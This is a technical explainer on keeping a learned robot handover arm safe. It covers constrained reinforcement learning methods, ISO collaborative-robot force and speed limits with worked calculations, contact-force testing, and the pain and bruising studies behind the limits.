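The minimising $u$ is the force that a share $\alpha$ of handovers stays below, and the second term adds the average excess beyond it. With $\alpha=0.99$, the formula gives the mean peak force in the worst 1 per cent of handovers, which is 55 N for policy A and 1,000 N for policy B. Only A would meet a cap of 60 N on this measure. Both policies would meet a cap of 50 N on the mean over all handovers, which is 10.45 N for A and 19.9 N for B.

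However, a CVaR cap still limits only an average. If nine of the ten worst handovers peak at 10 N and the other at 510 N, their average is 60 N, which satisfies the 60 N cap. CVaR also adds nothing to a 0-or-1 cost, because every over-limit contact in the worst 1 per cent has a cost of 1, whatever its force.

Experiments give no strong reason to trust a policy because it was trained with a particular type of constraint. He and colleagues trained wheeled robots to drive around obstacles and assigned a cost of 1 to every step spent too close to one. Robots trained with their CVaR method collided in 1.7 per cent of runs, and those trained with an older CVaR method collided in 24 per cent. The method with the lowest average cost constrained only the expected cost, and its robots collided in 4.0 per cent of runs. The results varied so much that the difference between 1.7 and 4.0 per cent could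 be due to chance.

A limit at every step needs a different calculation. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, start from a safety margin $\ell(s)$, which is positive in safe states and negative in violations. For the arm, it could be 50 N minus the current contact force. They define the value of a state as

$$V(s)=\max_{\pi}\ \min_{t\ge 0}\ \gamma^{t}\,\ell(s_t)$$

If $V(s)$ is at least 0, some policy can keep the force within the limit from that state onwards, but if $V(s)$ is negative, every policy will eventually exceed the limit. Discounting shrinks a late violation here but cannot change its sign. Training optimizes the policy for reward where the estimated value is well above 0, and elsewhere only for returning to safety.

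The formula describes a hard limit, but the trained policy did not keep to it. A neural network has to estimate $V$. The learning rule also averages over possible next states, so it accounts for the worst moment in time but not the worst possible next state. On a simulated task in which an arm reached past an obstacle, the trained policy got to its goal without a violation in 45 per cent of episodes.

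### Contact force in training

In *ContactRL*, contact force enters training through the reward. Mulkana and colleagues give the policy a safety reward whenever the gripper touches the hand. They write it in two parts, one for forces up to the 50 N threshold and one for forces above it, but both reduce to

$$r_{\text{safety}} = 50 - F_N$$

where $F_N$ is the contact force in newtons. The reward therefore falls by one point per newton on both sides of the threshold, and nothing special happens at 50 N.

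In the final version this reward has a weight of 2, and reaching the object earns a bonus of 500 points. Ignoring the smaller terms for distance and motion, a single contact at 300 N would lose the policy $2\times 250=500$ points, which cancels the bonus. A contact at 250 N, five times the threshold, would still net 100 points. The policy learned to touch the hand more gently than that because gentle contact earns more reward, but no budget ruled out harder contact.

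Adding the force reward cut the share of simulated episodes above 50 N from 52 to 13 per cent. Doubling the reward's weight made the robot overly cautious. The share fell to 0.2 per cent only in the version that also had terms for smooth motion and for slowing down near the hand.

Mulkana and colleagues compared this policy with two constrained algorithms over 1,000 simulated episodes with five training seeds.

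| Method | Successful reaches | Episodes above 50 N | Mean force and standard deviation | Over-limit contacts per hour at 60 handovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ContactRL* | 87.17% | 0.20% | 9.90 ± 14.70 N | 0.12 |
| CPO | 33.33% | 2.41% | 6.09 ± 44.02 N | 1.4 |
| Lagrangian soft actor-critic | 55.60% | 0.20% | 14.77 ± 29.55 N | 0.12 |

CPO had the lowest mean force and by far the highest violation rate. Its forces varied so widely that the mean is a poor guide to the hardest contacts. Mulkana and colleagues do not report the budgets they gave the two constrained algorithms, so either one may have met its budget while the robot still struck the hand too hard. The comparison therefore does not show that constraints work worse than rewards.

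When the researchers added random variation to the trained policy's actions in simulation, to imitate real conditions, the gripper sometimes sped up late in the approach. They concluded that the policy "alone cannot guarantee safety" and added the energy-limiting layer, a type of control barrier function. With their assumed moving mass of 0.93 kg, the cap of 0.30 joules corresponds to a top speed of about 0.80 metres a second.

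The 360 real handovers with the layer on covered five objects in two positions on the palm, and the peak force stayed below 7 N in 95 per cent of them. The researchers had told participants to act cautiously, and some moved their hands slightly to help the gripper pick up the object. These forces are good evidence about handovers between a slow gripper and a cooperative person.

### Constraints on vision-language-action models

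A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "hand me the bracket", into robot movements. Developers usually train these models by *imitation*, in which the network learns to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations. Imitation training has an error measure but no cost or budget, so the maker of a policy trained only this way has no cost constraint to cite.

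Training on safe demonstrations does not ensure safe behaviour. In the experiments for *SafeDojo* (2026), a method for adding a constraint to VLAs, the researchers fine-tuned one model only on collision-free demonstrations. On the 16 simulated tasks with obstacles close to the target object, that model still hit an obstacle in 36 per cent of episodes on average. High task success does not imply safety either. Fan and colleagues found 15 tabletop policies that succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time and still broke a safety rule in 18 to 28 per cent of episodes.

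SafeVLA, a training method from 2025, applied the constrained problem to these models. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes a formulation with several costs, each with its own budget. Tayal and Nambi classify SafeVLA as a Lagrangian method and used it as their baseline. On a household navigation task, it reduced the average cost per episode from 13.2 to 1.82. When the robot also had to fetch an object, the cost fell only from 14.1 to 8.98, compared with 5.50 for Tayal and Nambi's own method.

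On the 16 obstacle tasks, SafeVLA collided in 29 per cent of episodes and *SafeDojo* in 27 per cent. The constraints thus removed roughly a quarter of the collisions that remained after imitation. *VLSA* (2025) criticises this kind of training for treating safety as a soft objective, with no explicit mechanism to enforce a boundary while the robot runs, and the collision rates support this criticism.

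*SafeDojo* also shows how a policy can meet a budget and still collide often. It trains the policy inside a learned video model, which predicts what the camera would see after each action. A second network predicts the probability of contact at each step, and the cost is the average of the 16 highest predictions in an episode. The selected policy had a predicted cost of 0.101 against a budget of 0.2, yet it hit an obstacle in 28 per cent of episodes on the task used for tuning. The researchers warn that the predicted cost does not establish that the policy meets the original constraint in deployment. They also note that their yes-or-no collision labels do not record force.

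*SafeDojo* then tested its policy on real arms, in ten trials of each of five tasks with a box in the way. The policy finished the task without touching the box in 70 per cent of trials, compared with 36 per cent for SafeVLA. This is a large improvement, but the costs in these VLA experiments count hazards such as contact with furniture and other objects. Engineers who adapted such a model to the handover arm would have to write a new cost for force on a person. To simulate that force, they would also need a more realistic model of a person than the flat hand in *ContactRL*, which has no fingers that could get trapped.

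## How the standards turn a contact limit into a speed limit

The second premise is that the force limit in the cost protects the worker. Engineers can take this limit from robot safety standards, which set one for each region of the body. The standards also give a way to convert a force limit into a speed limit. This is useful because a controller can cap the arm's speed before contact, whereas the force of a collision can peak within a few hundredths of a second, which leaves little time to react.

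### What changed in 2025

ISO 10218 is ISO's standard for factory robots. Part 1 covers the robot as its manufacturer supplies it. Part 2 covers the complete application and assumes that the people near it are working adults. Most of the rules for sharing space with a robot were in a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066 of 2016, until ISO revised the standard in February 2025 and moved most of them into Part 2.

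The contents list of BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025), the British edition, labels Annex L, which contains the formula for keeping a robot and a person apart, as normative, so anyone who claims to follow the standard must apply it. Annex M, on contact limits, and Annex N, on testing them, are informative, which means they are guidance. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, report that ISO carried the contact limits over from the 2016 specification unchanged. The limits may still change. ISO said in 2016 that it expected the values to evolve, and *Collaborative Safety*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, lists a successor on biomechanical thresholds, ISO 15066-1, on which work began in June 2025.

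Part 1 now divides industrial robots into two classes. Matthias Umbreit, a member of ISO's robotics committee, writes in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* that Class 1 is for very weak robots that can reasonably be judged to pose no significant hazard. Class 1 safety functions can therefore be less reliable than those of Class 2, which covers all other industrial robots. An arm with 16 kg of moving parts almost certainly belongs in Class 2. Umbreit also reports that both parts have been harmonised standards under the EU's outgoing Machinery Directive since 7 September 2026.

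Neither class makes a robot collaborative, nor does built-in force limiting. A US technical report on contact testing, in the abstract published by StandICT.eu, warns against treating a robot with this feature as safe "out of the box".

### Guiding, separation and contact

The 2025 standard describes three methods for collaborative applications. In *hand-guided control*, the worker leads the arm by hand, which suits jobs such as positioning a heavy part. The example arm approaches the worker on its own, so it needs one of the other two methods.

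*Speed and separation monitoring* (SSM) slows or stops the robot before a person can reach it. The robot must always be at least the *protective separation distance* from the nearest person while it moves. In the simple case of constant speeds, this distance is

$$S_p = v_h\,(T_r+T_s) + v_r\,T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

Here $v_h$ and $v_r$ are the speeds of the person and the robot towards each other, $T_r$ is the time the system takes to react, and $T_s$ and $S_s$ are the time and distance the robot then needs to stop. The intrusion distance $C$ allows for how far a body part can get past the sensor before the sensor detects it. $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

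*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) works through an example with a person walking at 1.6 m/s, a robot moving at 1.0 m/s, a reaction time of 0.2 s and braking at 2.0 m/s². The last three terms add up to 0.33 m. The robot takes 0.5 s and 0.25 m to stop, so

$$S_p = 1.6\times 0.7 + 1.0\times 0.2 + 0.25 + 0.33 = 1.90\ \text{m}$$

More than half of this distance is what the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes. The total rises to about 2.86 m if braking weakens to 1.2 m/s², the reaction takes 60 ms longer and the position errors grow by 0.10 m. An installation that was adequate when new can therefore stop being adequate as its brakes wear.

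The distance also depends heavily on how fast the integrator expects people to move. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumed a top human speed of 0.8 m/s in a small workspace. With the paper's other values, and assuming steady braking, the distance comes to about 0.35 m. ISO 13855, the standard on positioning safeguards, uses 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand, which would raise the distance to 0.63 m.

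SSM suits a learned policy in one respect, because its formula uses the robot's speed and braking but not its planned path. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory robot with learned behaviour whose monitor places a sphere around each link of the arm. The monitor recalculates the spheres' radii every 0.1 s, enlarging them as the robot speeds up, and the robot stops when a person enters one. Interventions increased production time by 11 per cent.

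The stopping time still has to be known. For an arm bolted to the floor, it depends on the brakes, the load and the posture, which an engineer can test without the policy. A humanoid's stopping time depends on the policy that keeps it upright and on where it is in its stride. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) could therefore only bound the separation distance using the worst measured stopping time, and it does not claim that the result is certified.

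SSM cannot cover the whole handover. The worker at the example arm stands well inside the required 1.90 m, and slowing the arm to 0.25 m/s reduces that distance only to 0.92 m. The arm could fetch a part at full speed while nobody is near, then stop and hold it out for the worker to take. If the arm must move while the worker is within reach, the integrator needs the third method.

*Power and force limiting* (PFL) permits contact but caps its force and pressure. ISO distinguishes two kinds of contact. In *quasi-static* contact, the robot can clamp a body part against an object such as a bench. In *transient* contact, the body part is free and can recoil. For most of the body, the 2016 specification allows twice as much force in transient contact as in quasi-static contact.

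### From newtons to metres per second

The standard finds the speed at which a collision reaches a given force by treating the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them. In the calculation, which Zanella and colleagues set out, the robot approaches at speed $v$ and has an *effective mass* $m_R$, the mass it presents along the direction of contact. The body part has mass $m_H$ and is at rest. The spring represents soft tissue with stiffness $k$.

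The spring is most compressed, and the force greatest, when the two masses move at the same speed $v_*$. Momentum is conserved, so

$$v_* = \frac{m_R}{m_R+m_H}\,v$$

The moving masses have less kinetic energy at that moment than the robot had before contact:

$$\tfrac12 m_R v^2-\tfrac12(m_R+m_H)v_*^2=\tfrac12\,\mu v^2,\qquad \mu=\frac{m_R\,m_H}{m_R+m_H}$$

The quantity $\mu$ is called the reduced mass. The missing energy is in the spring, which stores $F^2/2k$ when it pushes back with force $F$. Setting the two energies equal, with $F$ at its limit, gives the highest permitted speed:

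$$v_{\max}=\frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k\,\mu}}$$

If the person is also moving, $v_{\max}$ limits the relative speed. The 2016 specification derives the same formula by assuming a perfectly inelastic collision, in which the bodies do not bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues show that this assumption is unnecessary, because the force peaks before any bounce.

Suppose the example arm hits the worker's chest. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, reproduce the specification's values for the chest: a quasi-static limit of 140 N, a stiffness of 25 N/mm and a mass of 40 kg. The transient limit is twice 140 N, or 280 N. The specification estimates a robot's effective mass as half its moving mass plus its payload, which for this arm is

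$$m_R=\frac{16}{2}+2=10\ \text{kg}$$

The reduced mass is then $10\times 40/50=8$ kg, and the speed limit for a free impact is

$$v_{\max}=\frac{280}{\sqrt{25{,}000\times 8}}\approx 0.63\ \text{m/s}$$

At this speed, the model predicts that the chest compresses by 11 mm and that the force peaks 28 ms after contact. If the worker is leaning towards the arm at 0.3 m/s, the arm may move at no more than 0.33 m/s.

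Now suppose the worker's back is against a shelf. The chest cannot recoil, which is equivalent to giving it infinite mass, so $\mu$ becomes the arm's full 10 kg. With the quasi-static limit,

$$v_{\max}=\frac{140}{\sqrt{25{,}000\times 10}}=0.28\ \text{m/s}$$

The table gives the results for the chest and two other regions the arm might hit. It also includes an intermediate case, in which the lower limit applies but the body part can still recoil.

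| Region | Quasi-static limit | Stiffness | Mass | Free, transient limit | Free, quasi-static limit | Clamped, quasi-static limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 140 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.63 m/s | 0.31 m/s | 0.28 m/s |
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.36 m/s | 0.68 m/s | 0.16 m/s |
| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.14 m/s | 0.14 m/s | 0.08 m/s |

The specification does not double the limit for the face, skull or forehead, so the first two speeds for the face are the same. If the integrator cannot rule out contact with the face, the face limit applies to every movement within reach of the worker's head.

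The same spring model can be used to check the 0.30-joule energy cap in the *ContactRL* trials. If all of that energy went into a clamped hand, the force would peak at $\sqrt{2\times 75{,}000\times 0.30}\approx 212$ N, which is above the quasi-static limit of 140 N and more than four times the researchers' own threshold of 50 N. The forces they measured were far lower, but the participants' hands were free to move.

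### Clamping, mass and contact area

The permitted speed is eight times as high for a free hand as for a clamped one, because a free hand is light and moves out of the way, while a hand pinned to the bench has to absorb the arm's full impact.

Zanella and colleagues criticise the 2016 specification for handling clamping only by lowering the force limit, without changing the mass in the formula. The intermediate case in the table uses that approach. For the chest, leaving the mass unchanged makes little difference (0.31 against 0.28 m/s). But according to the specification's own model, an arm that pinned a hand at 0.68 m/s would press on it with about 590 N, more than four times the limit. An integrator should use 0.16 m/s wherever the arm could trap a hand, or redesign the bench so that it cannot.

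It is not always clear which limit applies either. Many arms detect a collision and pull back within a fraction of a second, so a contact can be both clamped and brief. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, found that the specification defines the two kinds of contact in one place by whether the body part can recoil and in another by how long the contact lasts as well. For a hand that the example arm pins for a tenth of a second, an integrator could therefore arrive at three different speeds:

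- 1.36 m/s, by treating the contact as transient and using the ordinary mass of a hand;
- 0.32 m/s, by using the transient limit but treating the hand as immovable;
- 0.16 m/s, by treating the contact as quasi-static.

In practice, testers often apply both limits in turn. In *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022), for example, the force could reach 280 N during the first half second and had to stay below 140 N after that. This timing determines which limit to compare with a measurement, but not which mass to use in the formula. The doubling is based on evidence about how people tolerate brief loads, and because speed is proportional to force, any error in the factor produces the same relative error in the speed.

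The arm's effective mass is uncertain too. Half the moving mass plus the payload is a single number for every posture, but a real arm is harder to push in some directions than in others. When it is nearly straight, for example, a push along its length meets much more resistance than a push from the side. A more exact formula is

$$m_u(q)=\left(u^{\mathsf T} J(q)\,M(q)^{-1}J(q)^{\mathsf T}u\right)^{-1}$$

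where $q$ is the set of joint angles, $u$ is the direction of contact, $M$ describes the arm's inertia at its joints, and $J$ relates the joint speeds to the velocity of the point that makes contact.

Zanella and colleagues compared the two estimates in calculations for a small research arm, the Franka Panda, over a grid of positions and 20 directions at each. With the constant mass, the permitted speed for a free impact averaged 57 per cent of what the exact formula allowed for the chest, and 90 per cent for the hand. The hand is less affected because its small mass largely determines $\mu$. The constant mass is usually the more cautious choice, but it can be too low. If the example arm struck the chest in a posture where its effective mass was 20 kg instead of 10, a free impact at 0.63 m/s would produce about 360 N, over the limit of 280 N.

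Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose control software that makes the arm yield as if it were lighter, which would allow higher speeds. The software would have to respond very quickly, because the force on a free hand peaks about 4 ms after contact, based on the figures in the table.

The standards limit pressure as well as force. IBF Solutions explains that pressure limits matter most for sharp edges and force limits for broad surfaces such as the padded side of an arm. Suppose the limit for some spot on the chest were 150 N per square centimetre, and the arm held a bracket whose edge touched half a square centimetre. The pressure would reach its limit at 75 N, and the clamped speed would fall from 0.28 to 0.15 m/s. Holding the bracket flat side first might restore the higher speed. Zanella and colleagues treat permitted speed as proportional to contact area. That can be right only while pressure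 is the tighter constraint, since the force limit applies however broad the contact is.

They also point out that the standards do not address sustained or repeated loads, which can strain muscles and joints even when no single contact is too hard. A worker who takes a part from the example arm 60 times an hour may feel 480 small pushes in an eight-hour shift.

Kirschner and colleagues checked the formula against measurements on four commercial arms. They used it to calculate the speed at which each arm should produce 280 N on an immovable hand, then drove the arm into a measuring instrument at that speed. For two of the arms, the measured force exceeded the prediction by more than 100 N at one of the two test positions. They could calculate the posture-dependent mass for only one arm, and even with this more exact mass, the prediction was more than 100 N too low at one position. For contact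 with the back, the formula mostly overestimated the force by more than 100 N.

The researchers attribute the difficulty to things the model leaves out, including how sensitively the arm detects contact and how far it travels while braking. They advise against using the formula to estimate brief impact forces on the hand. The formula is still useful for choosing a starting speed for tests, but only measurements can show that the application respects the limits.

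### Measuring contact on site

In 2023, ISO published a specification for these measurements, ISO/PAS 5672, to help integrators apply Annex N and ISO/TS 15066. The instrument, which the specification calls a pressure-force measurement device, uses a spring and a layer of damping material to imitate the body part, while sensors record the force over time and the pressure across the surface. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) notes that Annex N gives values for the spring and the damping material, along with procedures for worst-case scenarios.

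The integrator starts with a list of places where the arm could touch someone, and decides for each one which body region is at risk and whether the arm could clamp it. ISO's test specification gives no method for identifying contact hazards, so the quality of the list depends on the risk assessment behind it. The integrator then fixes the instrument at the first of these places, runs the robot's program at working speed and lets the arm hit the instrument. If the force or the local pressure is above its limit, the integrator slows the arm and repeats the test.

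A fixed instrument behaves like a clamped body part. Pilz's *Validate human-robot applications with the collision measurement set PRMS*, a page from a maker of such instruments, explains that it cannot reproduce a free impact, so testers convert the reading with a method proposed by the Fraunhofer IFF research institute. In the two-mass model, the conversion would multiply the reading by

$$\sqrt{\frac{m_H}{m_R+m_H}}$$

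For the example arm, the conversion factor is 0.89 for the chest but only 0.24 for the hand, so a reading of 400 N would become 95 N on a free hand and pass easily. If the hand is resting on the bench when the arm reaches it, the force would seriously exceed the limit even though the converted reading passed.

The instrument's spring can also differ in stiffness from the body part. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, provides a free conversion table that corrects for this and reduces the number of measurements needed.

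Even so, the work is slow. Kirschner and colleagues needed about 0.87 hours to find a permissible speed for one contact point and one body part, without measuring the pressure distribution. With three contact points and two body parts, that comes to 5.2 hours. They conclude that even a minor change to the cell can take up to a working day, because the integrator has to validate the forces again.

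### When the path is not fixed

This procedure works best for a robot that repeats the same motions. A conventional program takes the arm through the same positions at the same speeds in every cycle, so a few tests at the worst places can represent all later cycles. The handover policy moves the arm to wherever the worker's hand is, so the arm's posture at contact changes from one handover to the next. Its effective mass, the part's leading edge, and the surfaces it could trap a hand against change too.

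Testing every possibility is impractical. Suppose the handovers take place within a cube 40 cm on each side. A grid with points 5 cm apart, the spacing Zanella and colleagues used in their calculations, has 729 positions, and 20 directions of approach at each would make 14,580 tests for a single body part. At 0.87 hours each, they would take almost eight working years. Many of these tests would be nearly identical, but the integrator needs a reason to believe that the tests left out would give no worse results than those carried out.

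Kirschner and colleagues suggest measuring each type of robot in advance to map the expected force at a given speed and position. Such a map could supply a speed limit that varies with the arm's position, which would suit a policy well. Their map covers only two positions, however, so someone would first have to measure many more.

More measurements would also not solve the problem that a policy may behave differently towards the measuring instrument than towards a person. A fixed program runs into both in the same way, but a policy reacts to what its cameras and force sensors register. It may not recognise a metal box on a stand as a hand, and may avoid it, slow down or push harder than it would with a worker. Three repetitions of one test may also follow different paths. The integrator could make the test repeatable by replaying recorded movements of the policy as a fixed program, but the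 test would then omit the policy's response to the contact.

A more practical approach is to restrict the policy so that the worst contact is the same whatever path the arm takes. The integrator can cap the arm's speed near the worker, forbid nearly straight postures, keep the arm below head height, cover sharp edges and remove surfaces that could trap a hand. The integrator then needs to test only the extremes of what remains possible. This works only if something more dependable than the policy enforces the restrictions.

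The speed limit may add little time. At 0.16 m/s, the limit for a clamped hand, the last 30 cm of a handover take just under two seconds, and the example arm has a minute for each part. Even the clamped limit for the face would add only about two seconds more. These delays would be harder to accommodate on a line that needed a part every five seconds.

A speed limit also gives the engineers a better constraint for training. A constraint on contact force depends on the simulator's contact model and its crude imitation of a hand. A constraint on the number of steps in which the arm approaches the worker faster than 0.16 m/s requires only accurate simulated speeds and distances. A policy trained this way should rarely trigger the speed monitor. If the 0.16 m/s limit is wrong, however, the policy would be trained to the wrong speed, and only measurements on the physical arm can reveal the error.

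## What the pain and injury studies support

A speed limit calculated from a force limit protects the worker only if the force limit does. Most of the evidence for the force limits comes from laboratory experiments in which researchers pressed or struck volunteers until it hurt. Very few experiments continued until a bruise appeared. The claim that the force limits protect workers therefore also depends on the assumption that pain comes well before injury.

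### From discomfort to serious injury

As the force on a hand or chest increases, a person first feels *discomfort*, an unpleasant pressure that does not yet hurt. *Pain onset* is the point where the pressure begins to hurt, and *maximum bearable pain* is the point where the person cannot stand any more or fears an injury. *Bruising* is bleeding under the skin from broken blood vessels. Researchers who study the onset of blunt injury look for a bruise or swelling.

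*Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (Kirschner, Huber and colleagues, 2026) sorts outcomes into classes from S0 (pain or skin marks that fade) to S4 (death). A skin wound that needs only first aid is S1. A reasonable threshold for *serious injury* is S2, which includes fractures and damaged tendons.

ISO's 2016 specification rules out even slight injuries and sets its limits at pain onset. Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, give two reasons for this choice. Accurate data on mild injury did not exist, partly because it is hard to justify injuring volunteers to get them. Pain was also thought to start at lower forces than injury, so a limit that prevented pain would prevent injury too. Pain is also more practical to test, because a volunteer can stop as soon as it hurts, whereas a bruise may not show until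 later.

German guidance has been more flexible. IFA's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, a page from the research institute of the German accident insurers, gives the permitted severity as the onset of either pain or injury, depending on the collision risk that the assessor identifies.

### Pressing and striking volunteers

The pressure limits in the 2016 specification come from a study at the University of Mainz, which IFA's *Pain threshold map* describes. Researchers tested about 100 people at 29 points on the body. They held each body part still and pressed on it with a rounded square plunger with 14 mm sides. The force rose by 2 to 5 newtons a second until the person pushed a button to signal pain. At that rate, the force takes at least 28 seconds to reach 140 N, while the force of a robot hitting a free hand peaks after about 4 milliseconds in the standard's collision model.

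The specification's force limits had a weaker basis. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) reports that these limits came from a literature survey and were meant to be preliminary. To replace them, the researchers tested 112 people at 28 body sites with both slow pressure and impacts.

For slow pressure they used an *algometer*, the type of pressing device used in Mainz. For impacts they used a pendulum weighing about 6.5 or 16.5 kg, roughly the range of effective mass they expected a collaborative robot to have. They raised its speed in small steps until the volunteer said "stop", and set the pain threshold midway between the last painless force and the first painful one. Sleep masks and headphones kept the volunteers from bracing themselves.

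Not everyone took every test. The pendulum struck the hands of 40 people but the breastbones of only 20, and the impact limit for the chest muscle is based on data from 10 men.

Three other experiments used only men:

- Park and colleagues pressed slowly on 90 men, aged 20 to 50, at 15 sites. Average pain thresholds ranged from 65 N/cm² over a nerve in the arm to 196 N/cm² on the back of the hand.
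- Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, pressed on 40 men in their twenties at 29 sites, and continued past pain onset to the most that each man could bear.
- Han, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, struck 37 men, aged 19 to 32, on the upper arm and thigh with a pendulum of about 13 kg. Unlike Behrens and colleagues, they left the limb free to move.

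The studies defined "pain onset" somewhat differently. Behrens and colleagues told volunteers to stop at a slight pain. Park and colleagues set it at 4 to 5 on a ten-point scale, which they explained as half the peak pain of shutting a toe in a door. Differences between studies' results may therefore partly reflect the instructions given to volunteers.

The Mainz pressures are also hard to reproduce. Behrens and colleagues repeated the test on 11 people with an identical plunger, and the Mainz thresholds were on average 2.8 times as high as theirs. The abdomen differed most, at 335 N/cm² in Mainz and 49 N/cm² in the repeat. Mainz reported a force of only 36 N there, although 335 N/cm² over one square centimetre is 335 N. Park and colleagues' results were much closer to those of the repeat.

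*Human-Robot Collaboration* (Behrens and Pliske, 2019), an earlier report on the same volunteers, concluded that the Mainz pressures did not represent people's pain thresholds and recommended different values for future standards. ISO nevertheless kept the 2016 limits in its 2025 revision, according to Zanella and colleagues. The limit for slow pressure on the palm, where a worker receives a part, is 260 N/cm², but the 2022 study proposes 60 N/cm². IFA reports that the standards committees have the newer results and will take them into account in the next revision.

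### What the 75th percentile means

Pain thresholds vary so much that whoever sets a limit has to decide how many people it should spare from pain. The 2016 specification uses the 75th percentile of the measured thresholds, and Behrens and colleagues followed it. About three in four people would already feel pain at this limit, because their thresholds are below it.

The 2022 study makes it possible to calculate this for other forces. The researchers fitted a log-logistic distribution to the thresholds, in which the share of people who feel pain at a force $F$ is

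$$P(F)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ln F-\beta_0)/\alpha}}$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the logarithm of the median threshold and $\alpha$ describes how widely people differ. Solving for the force at which a share $q$ of people feel pain gives

$$F_q=e^{\beta_0}\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{\alpha}$$

For a blunt impact on the back of the hand, the fitted values are $\beta_0=5.25$ and $\alpha=0.26$, so

$$F_{0.5}\approx 191\ \text{N},\qquad F_{0.75}=191\times 3^{0.26}\approx 254\ \text{N},\qquad F_{0.05}=191\times\left(\tfrac{1}{19}\right)^{0.26}\approx 89\ \text{N}$$

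Behrens and colleagues round the 75th percentile to a proposed limit of 250 N. The standard's limit for the same contact is 280 N, at which about 81 per cent of people would feel pain. To prevent pain in 95 per cent of people, an integrator would have to use a limit of 89 N. The example arm could then hit a free hand at no more than 0.43 m/s, compared with 1.36 m/s under the standard's limit.

These percentages are estimates from 40 people. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 75th percentile runs from 206 to 315 N, and the 5th percentile is even less certain because it depends on the few most sensitive participants.

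The same force can be harmless on one part of the body and painful on another. A force of 50 N, the threshold in *ContactRL*, would hurt fewer than 1 per cent of people on the back of the hand, but about half of them on the chewing muscle in the cheek. A phrase such as "twenty times the threshold of pain", from the lawsuit against Figure AI, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the body site and the percentile.

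The percentile also depends on who is in the group. For body sites where men and women differed, Behrens and colleagues calculated their limits for a workforce that is 70 per cent male. Their fit implies that an impact on the breastbone at the proposed limit would be painful for about nine in ten women and six in ten men.

### The chest limit and the hand limit

The table compares the standard's force limits, in newtons, with the 75th percentile for pain onset in the newer experiments.

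| Site and contact | Standard | Behrens and colleagues, 2022 | Han and colleagues, 2022 | Han and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breastbone, clamped | 140 | 80 | 50 | – |
| Chest muscle, clamped | 140 | 60 | 33 | – |
| Back of the hand, clamped | 140 | 150 | 87–96 | – |
| Breastbone or chest muscle, impact | 280 | 110 | – | – |
| Back of the hand, impact | 280 | 250 | – | – |
| Upper arm (deltoid), impact | 300 | 110 | – | 168–272 |
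| Thigh, impact | 440 | 200 | – | 255–311 |

The standard roughly agrees with the measurements of Behrens and colleagues for the hand, but its impact limit for the chest is about two and a half times theirs. According to their fit, an impact of 280 N on the chest would hurt about 98 per cent of people. In the tests behind that fit, Behrens and Pliske recorded no pain threshold above 240 N on the breastbone or 221 N on the chest muscle.

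In the earlier example, in which the arm hits the worker's chest and the worker can recoil, the lower limit reduces the permitted speed from 0.63 m/s to

$$v_{\max}=\frac{110}{\sqrt{25{,}000\times 8}}\approx 0.25\ \text{m/s}$$

If the worker's back is against a shelf, the 60 N limit for the clamped chest muscle reduces it from 0.28 to 0.12 m/s.

The proposed chest limit may be too strict for someone who can move away. On the upper arm, the thresholds in the 2024 experiment were about 1.5 to 2.4 times those of Behrens and colleagues, depending on whether the pendulum carried a narrow wedge or a broad cylinder. Han and colleagues attribute the difference to the freely moving limb and the larger contact area, and note that their volunteers were all men. But even multiplied by 2.4, the proposed chest limit would be about 260 N, still below the standard's 280 N. The standard's chest limit is therefore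 hard to defend as a pain limit, though it might still prevent injury.

### Whether pain comes before a bruise

In *A statistical model to predict the occurrence of blunt impact injuries*, Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption that pain limits prevent injury, which they say nobody had tested until recently. They struck 22 volunteers at four sites on the hand and arm, increasing the intensity over several weeks until a bruise or swelling appeared. They then calculated the level at which a quarter of people would have such an injury and compared it with existing pain limits. The limits gave suitable protection at only some of the four sites.

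This result is less reassuring than an earlier one. In 2022, Behrens and colleagues cited initial findings from volunteer studies that blunt injury begins at about three times the limit for pain onset. None of their own 112 volunteers was even slightly injured. The two results are compatible if three is a rough average and the ratio is much lower at some places on the body.

The share of people an impact bruises depends heavily on the ratio of bruising thresholds to pain thresholds. If bruising thresholds on the back of the hand had the same spread as the pain thresholds but three times the median, or about 570 N, an impact at the 75th percentile for pain, 254 N, would bruise about 4 per cent of people. If the ratio were only 1.5, it would bruise about 39 per cent. In the injury formula for the example arm, these bruises count towards $q$, the probability that a handover injures the worker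 without exceeding the limit, so a policy could cause them and still meet a cost budget of zero.

*From Head to Toe* (Behrens and Elkmann, 2019), a presentation of preliminary results, states that the force and pressure thresholds for pain exceed those for injury. Taken literally, this means that people can be injured before they feel pain. The statement contradicts the threefold ratio and may be a mistake, since the slides do not show the comparison behind it. In one of the filmed tests, though, a volunteer rated an impact of 928 N at only 3 on the pain scale, so a low pain score does not imply a low force.

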